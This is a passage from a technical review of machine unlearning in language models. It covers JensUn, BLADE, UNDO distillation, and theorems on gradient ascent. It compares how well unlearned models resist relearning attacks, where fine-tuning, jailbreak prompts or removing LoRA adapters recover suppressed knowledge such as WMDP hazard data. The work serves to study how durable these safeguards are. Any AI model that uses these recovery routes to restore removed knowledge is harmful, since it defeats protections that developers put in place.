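JensUn, the method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, has no simulated attacker. It addresses the unlimited downward push of GA and the short runs that the resulting damage makes necessary. The forget loss trains the model to answer "No idea", repeated or shortened to match the length of the original answer. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's output distribution $P$ and the refusal $Q$:

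$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

For each token, this divergence lies between zero and $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The retain loss uses the same divergence to compare the current and original models' outputs on the retain set.

If the next refusal token has probability $q$, the absolute values of the gradient across all the logits add up to

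$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

The total is $2(1-q)$ for ordinary training towards the refusal, which amounts to minimising a KL divergence, and $2(1-p)$ for GA, where $p$ is the probability of the answer to be forgotten. The table compares these totals for a one-token answer. GA and NPO lower the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.001, while the other two losses raise the refusal's probability from 0.001 to 0.99.

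| | GA | NPO ($\beta = 0.1$) | KL towards refusal | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| Probability of 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| End | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

GA's gradient is largest at the end of training, while KL's is largest at the start, when the model still matches the original and the retain loss has no gradient to oppose it. JensUn's gradient is small at both ends, which gives the retain loss's gradient time to grow and lets training settle.

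JensUn also differs from GA and NPO in that it lowers the logit of every competing token, including the true answer, in proportion to the token's current probability. If the logits could move freely, the true answer would fall towards the wrong ones but never below them, so it would not become conspicuously unlikely as "1948" did under GA. But the loss still depends only on outputs, so a model can minimise it perfectly by answering "No idea" while retaining the fact.

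### Relearning after JensUn

The researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B on 100 open-ended questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Battle of Talas. They marked a question correct if the model answered any of several paraphrases of it correctly, and the original model scored 76%. They ran unlearning for 400 steps, or 200 where stated, then trained each model for 600 steps on either unrelated facts or the retain set.

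| | Remembered after unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL towards refusal | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The KL method trained toward the same refusal as JensUn, so the target cannot explain JensUn's advantage. The divergence may not explain all of it, because JensUn also used a learning rate more than three times as high and gave the forget loss twice as much weight relative to the retain loss. The high learning rate was not enough by itself, since GradDiff used the same rate as JensUn and forgot far less durably.

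Doubling the length of training made JensUn much more resistant to later training on the retain set, but had no such effect on GradDiff. Longer runs may slowly erode stored knowledge, or they may only train the refusal more deeply.

The researchers tried NPO+SAM on the same questions. After 400 steps, the model recalled 15% of the facts, and benign relearning raised this to 58%. They tuned the method only lightly and say they could not get it to work on this dataset. The result shows that SAM does not guarantee resistance to relearning, but it is weak evidence against a well-tuned version.

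In a stronger test of JensUn, the researchers trained the unlearned model on forgotten facts from two of the five topics and questioned it about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 held-out questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model knew these topics as well as it knew the whole set, full recovery would be about 46 correct answers. In Deeb and Roger's version of this test, models unlearned with other methods recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy, compared with about 20% for JensUn.

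The five topics have little in common, so a separate block on each could have survived training on the others. A smaller test within the Salem topic makes that explanation less likely. After training on 10 of the 20 Salem questions, the model answered only 1 of the other 10 correctly.

This is the best evidence of durable forgetting among the methods here, and it directly tests for hidden knowledge that training on other forgotten facts might recover. But the reported scores cover only the held-out questions. High scores on the training questions would show that the weights were still easy to train, while low scores would make the test much less informative. Knowing whether the model refused or guessed wrong would also help, since a model that keeps answering "No idea" may still know the answer. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits recovered nothing, which rules out one kind of fragile suppression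 but not a robust refusal.

### Strong output scores and weak resistance

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, trained models to be uncertain about the forgotten text instead of refusing to answer. Their forget loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

where $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\tau = 0.7$. Once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, the gradient for that token is exactly zero. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this is as uncertain as an even choice among roughly 3,800 of them.

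The loss addresses both GA's endless push and the squeezing effect, because a confident paraphrase would keep the entropy low. Like TAR, BLADE has an inner training loop, but BLADE's loop repairs retained knowledge before each forgetting step. The retain loss's weight rises quickly if that loss exceeds a budget, then falls slowly.

BLADE did very well on output tests. When it was used to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of TOFU, the average probability of the original answers fell to 0.009, and two standard jailbreak prompts succeeded only 2.6% of the time. A retrained model gave those answers a probability of 0.116, so BLADE pushed them well below the level expected from a model that had never learned them.

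Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for one epoch on the forget set. A composite score for forgetting and usefulness had averaged about 0.82 across two model sizes and three forget sets, and it fell by an average of 69%. The score of PDU, a competing method that had also done well on outputs, fell by 61%. The tests used a single random seed. The fine-tuning data also contained the answers being tested, so without an oracle model for comparison, the drop does not show how much old knowledge had survived.

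BLADE's design is better evidence that the knowledge survives. It freezes all the original weights and trains only LoRA adapters, which make up about 0.2% of the parameters in a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper lists as an advantage that switching off the adapters leaves the original model intact. Anyone who receives the adapters separately can therefore undo the unlearning without any training. Merging the adapters into the weights would prevent this, but it would still make only a small, low-rank change to weights that hold the facts. Training all the weights instead damaged the model, reducing its score for retained knowledge on the Harry Potter benchmark from 0.658 to 0.306.

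## Whether further training of the same network can erase knowledge

BLADE keeps the original weights by design, but even methods that update every weight start from a network that already holds the knowledge. Some researchers think this is the root of the problem. They argue that if training only corrects a network's outputs, nothing in it removes the underlying knowledge, so erasure would require new weights or filtered training data. The competing explanation is that GA and NPO use poor objectives, which reward pushing answers below chance, and that most runs end too early. If so, a better loss and longer training might erase knowledge from the same network.

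### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

The best evidence that the starting weights matter comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. When Lee and colleagues used an oracle as the teacher, a student with random starting weights relearned as slowly as the oracle did. But anyone with an oracle doesn't need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlearned models as teachers.

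They applied GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt to their bilingual and arithmetic models. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. They then trained a randomly initialised network of the same design to copy the unlearned model's outputs on unlabelled text from the original training mix, which still included the Korean or the multiplication and division.

The students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The teachers still had these abilities, but their outputs barely showed them, so the students had little to copy. Unlearning the teacher required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering would have required labels for all of it.

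A student can still learn whatever its teacher fails to suppress. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher kept 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and 62% on addition and subtraction, while the MaxEnt teacher kept 1.3% and 80%. The RMU student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student. The same problem should affect facts. If unlearning blocks a fact in English but not in French, and the distillation text includes French articles, the student could learn the fact from the teacher's French predictions.

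### UNDO

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs):

1. Unlearn the material with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt, and keep the result as the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs, until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or has gone through the training data once.

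The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$, the copy is identical to the teacher, so the distillation loss is already zero and nothing changes. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the copy is a new random network. In between, the damage gives training something to repair. The teacher's outputs reward rebuilding the English but not the Korean.

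In the language setting, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the number of training steps needed to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. That figure is based on the number of training steps, but each distillation step also requires running the teacher. A teacher of the same size typically adds about a third to the compute per step, so the real saving is probably smaller.

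Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ already slowed the relearning of Korean noticeably. If erasure required an entirely new network, resistance to relearning should have stayed low until $\alpha$ was close to 1. Correcting an old network and training a new one therefore differ by degree. Still, coming close to an oracle required repeating much of the original training, as one would expect if the old weights were the main obstacle.

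The size of the noise makes this harder to interpret. The main runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so with $\alpha = 0.6$ each new weight was 0.4 times the old one plus 0.06 times a random one. If random and trained weights are about the same size, the noise is only 15% as large as what remains of the old weight.

In a test on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, Lee and colleagues multiplied every weight by 0.75 without adding noise. This erases nothing, because multiplying by 4/3 would restore the original weights exactly. Yet after distillation, the models resisted all the relearning attacks better than models that had undergone only unlearning. If they lost any knowledge, they must have lost it during distillation. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that erasure needs new weights, although slower relearning may also mean that the weights had become harder to train.

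General ability also fell in the WMDP test, where MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

UNDO counts as further training of the same network in the sense that it starts from the trained model and needs no filtered data. But it makes a larger change to the model than most unlearning methods attempt, so its success gives little reason to expect that a few hundred steps with a better forget loss would be enough to erase knowledge.

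### A proof that one ascent step can unlearn an example

In some simple networks, a single gradient-ascent step of the right size can make a trained classifier approximately match one that never saw a given example, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) proved in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*.

The linear case shows why. Long training with a standard loss brings a linear classifier close to the solution that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Its weights then have the form

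$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $y_i$ its label (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ its influence on the solution. Each example thus makes its own additive contribution. The loss gradient for an example points along the same line as that example's contribution, so an ascent step of the right size subtracts exactly $\lambda_i y_i x_i$.

Training on two inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label 1, gives the weights $(1,1)$. An ascent step of the right size on the second input then gives $(1,0)$, the same weights as training on the first input alone. If the second label had been −1, training would have given $(1,-1)$, and a step of the right size would again have given $(1,0)$. The final weights don't depend on the forgotten label, so this is erasure by Deeb and Roger's criterion. A step twice as large would give $(1,-1)$ in the first case and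 $(1,1)$ in the second, so anyone could read the label from the weights. Ascent can therefore erase an example, but too large a step reveals it again, just as an unusually low probability for "1948" does.

The proof makes three main assumptions. Training must have come close to a widest-margin solution. The inputs must have similar lengths and be almost at right angles, so that removing one example hardly affects the rest. The step size must match that example's influence $\lambda_i$.

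In a network with a ReLU layer, removing one example can switch neurons on or off for the others. Melamed and colleagues showed that a small correction to the weights prevents this, and that the unlearned network is close to the corrected one. The unlearned network is therefore near a possible solution for the remaining data, but retraining might reach a different one, since such a network can have many solutions. The result extends to small groups of examples if each example gets its own step size.

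Language models are far from meeting these conditions. For ten examples and 100 neurons, the theorem requires the dot product of any two inputs to be at most 0.0000025 in absolute value. Random inputs would typically need about a trillion dimensions for that. The constants in the proof are probably looser than necessary. A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns training examples, while unlearning usually targets facts. Many documents may state in similar words when the World Health Organization was founded, so their inputs are not nearly perpendicular. Removing one document's contribution would also leave the others in place.

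### When forgotten and retained examples overlap

Without nearly independent examples, ascent can move a model in the wrong direction. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, analysed a linear classifier whose training examples fall into groups, each with its own feature. In this model, the weight $w$ on a group's feature satisfies

$$w\,e^w = \frac{s}{\lambda}$$

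where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For ordinary training, $s$ is the group's share of the training data. For GradDiff, it is the group's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

Suppose a developer wants to remove 100 of 1,100 examples. One group has 210 examples, of which 10 are to go. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives:

| | $s$ | Weight on the group's feature |
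|---|---|---|
| Original model | 210/1,100 = 0.191 | 0.162 |
| Retrained model | 200/1,000 = 0.2 | 0.169 |
| GradDiff | 0.2 − 10/100 = 0.1 | 0.091 |

Retraining makes the model rely on the feature slightly more, because the group loses proportionally fewer examples than the rest of the data. But GradDiff makes the model rely on it much less, because some forgotten examples have it. Each GradDiff step moves the model's reliance on this feature further from the retrained model's, so stopping early does not help.

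Randomly chosen forget sets cause a similar problem. A retrained model should do about as well on them as on any new data, so an unlearned model that gets them all wrong does not resemble it. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most runs of ascent, with or without retain training, either barely changed the predictions or damaged the network. Some runs came close to retraining when the forget set was just ten random pictures, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point.

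These failures are stronger evidence against the objective of making performance on the forget set worse than against further training itself. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt methods without that objective, such as those that estimate each example's influence. However, they test whether predictions match those of retrained models, which does not show what the weights contain.

### When training leaves the old solution

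Even if the objective points in a useful direction, training may stay close to the original weights. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) derives conditions under which unlearning stays near the old solution or escapes from it.

They assume that the original model fits every training example perfectly, so each example's gradient is zero at the starting weights. They also treat the loss around that point as quadratic. Consider a single direction in which the retain loss has curvature $h_r$ and the forget loss has curvature $h_f$. If the forget loss has weight $a$ and the retain loss $1-a$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies a small displacement from the old solution by

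$$1 - \eta\big[(1-a)\,h_r - a\,h_f\big]$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $a = 0.3$ and both curvatures equal to 1, the factor is 0.96, so less than 2% of the displacement is left after 100 steps. If the forget loss has a curvature of 5 instead, the factor is 1.08, so the displacement grows about 2,200-fold in the same number of steps.

Random variation between training batches can also drive the model away, even where the average step would pull it back. For forget and retain sets of equal size $n$, Chang and Khanna's condition for certain escape becomes

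$$h \ge \frac{\sqrt{2}\,c}{\eta\,n\sqrt{n/B - 1}}$$

Here $h$ is the largest curvature of a weighted mix of the two losses, $B$ is the batch size, and $c$ is the coherence, which measures how much different examples curve the loss in the same directions. Higher learning rates and smaller batches make escape easier, while higher coherence makes it harder, because retain and forget updates then largely cancel. Below a lower threshold, the theory shows only that training can stay confined for some losses. The thresholds closely matched simulations designed to meet the theory's assumptions.

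The theory also predicts that memorised details of individual examples are easier to unlearn than patterns shared by many examples. Chang and Khanna tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding different amounts of noise to the images, because more noise forces a network to memorise more. After 450 unlearning steps, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a moderate amount and 5.6 with the most. The first two differ by less than the variation between runs.

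By this reasoning, an odd detail in a single document should be easier to remove than a fact that many documents support. Chang and Khanna caution that verbatim memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms. Their assumption of zero gradients also fits pretraining poorly, because no model can predict every next token of ordinary text with certainty. It may fit a model fine-tuned on TOFU better, because such a model gives the right answers a probability close to 1.

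A more serious limitation is that the theory treats any escape from the old solution as success, even if the model starts producing nonsense, and whether or not its weights still hold the fact. The analysis helps explain why cautious training can fail to change a model, but it doesn't show whether a larger change would erase anything.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Most of the theorems that appear to support the view that further training cannot be enough to erase knowledge are about matching a retrained model, which is a stricter requirement than erasing a fact.

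Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, studied methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. A learner might, for instance, output the smallest positive example it has seen. If one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5 and another at 3 and 9, the learner outputs 3 for both. If the 3 is then deleted, retraining would give 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it cannot get both right.

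Further training could erase the knowledge if the model had also stored the other examples. Radić and colleagues proved that, for learners of this kind, the information a model must store grows at least in proportion to the number of deletions it must support. A model designed for such unlearning may therefore need to memorise more than an ordinarily trained model does.

But the information missing in this example is about the retained data, not the deleted point. A method that always returned 7 would erase all trace of the 3, although it would be useless as a learner. Radić and colleagues rule out such methods by requiring that a model stay almost unchanged when there is nothing to forget. Access to the retained data would also remove the obstacle, and GradDiff and NPO with a retain loss have at least some of that data.

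*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* considers two linear models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders. Under the same gradient ascent, the difference between their predictions grows exponentially, so the paper concludes that they cannot both match one retrained model. Over a long run, this happens partly because gradient ascent on squared error has no end point. Over a short run, the conclusion depends on comparing both models with a single retrained model, although retraining in the two orders would also produce different models.

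Its experiments do show that the order of training affects unlearning in language models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on four datasets, varied when the safety data came in training, and then unlearned the safety refusals. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GA lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. For NPO, the figures were 2.2 and 0.7. The same number of unlearning steps can therefore suppress one model's answers much more than another's, even if both were trained on the same data.

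Regehr (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found that when an unlearned model must be very hard to distinguish from a retrained one, no method can be substantially more accurate than retraining. The result doesn't rule out a method that is as accurate as retraining but takes less computation. It also requires a loss with a single minimum, which a language model's loss does not have.

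Reisizadeh and colleagues address erasure more directly. They derived a lower bound on how much information about a fact the hidden layers retain, and it does not depend on the output layer. Changing only the output layer therefore cannot erase what the hidden layers encode. But GA and NPO usually update the hidden layers too, so this theorem does not rule out erasure by further training either.

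### Evidence from training in place

The remaining question is whether anyone has trained a language model in place, without distillation into a damaged or new network, until it relearned the removed knowledge like an oracle, a model never trained on that knowledge. Better objectives have narrowed the gap. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods mainly change the dominant components of a model's representations, which relearning easily restores. Targeting minor components reduced the recovery of WMDP knowledge and historical dates, with little effect on MMLU. But the model had learned these facts in pretraining, so there was no oracle for comparison. JensUn also had no oracle comparison, though its model recovered few held-out facts after training on others.

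The TOFU benchmark allows comparison with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. On TOFU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than GA and NPO, but less well than the retrained model.

Longer training is also becoming more practical. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model towards a fixed target computed from its own outputs, so continuing past the best stopping point does little harm. There is some evidence that larger weight changes produce deeper forgetting. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, moved models in a straight line from their original weights to their unlearned ones. Verbatim recall disappeared early on this path, and deeper forgetting came later. They measured forgetting through the models' outputs, so the later forgetting could still be suppression.

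Resistance to relearning can also come from damage to the model's general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 Llama 3.1 8B models that had unlearned WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

Luo and colleagues trained a bilingual model further on English alone, with no forget loss, and it came to relearn French almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. This is the clearest case of oracle-like relearning after training in place. The model's representations of French had also eroded, so deeper suppression was probably not the only cause. Further training of the same network can therefore remove an ability without new weights or distillation.

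Facts may last much longer than that, since Zheng and colleagues' model still held nearly all its old biographies after training on new ones. Further training can maintain most of the internal features behind an old fact about a person, because the new facts that replace it can share them, but it does not maintain the features behind a language that has disappeared from the training data.
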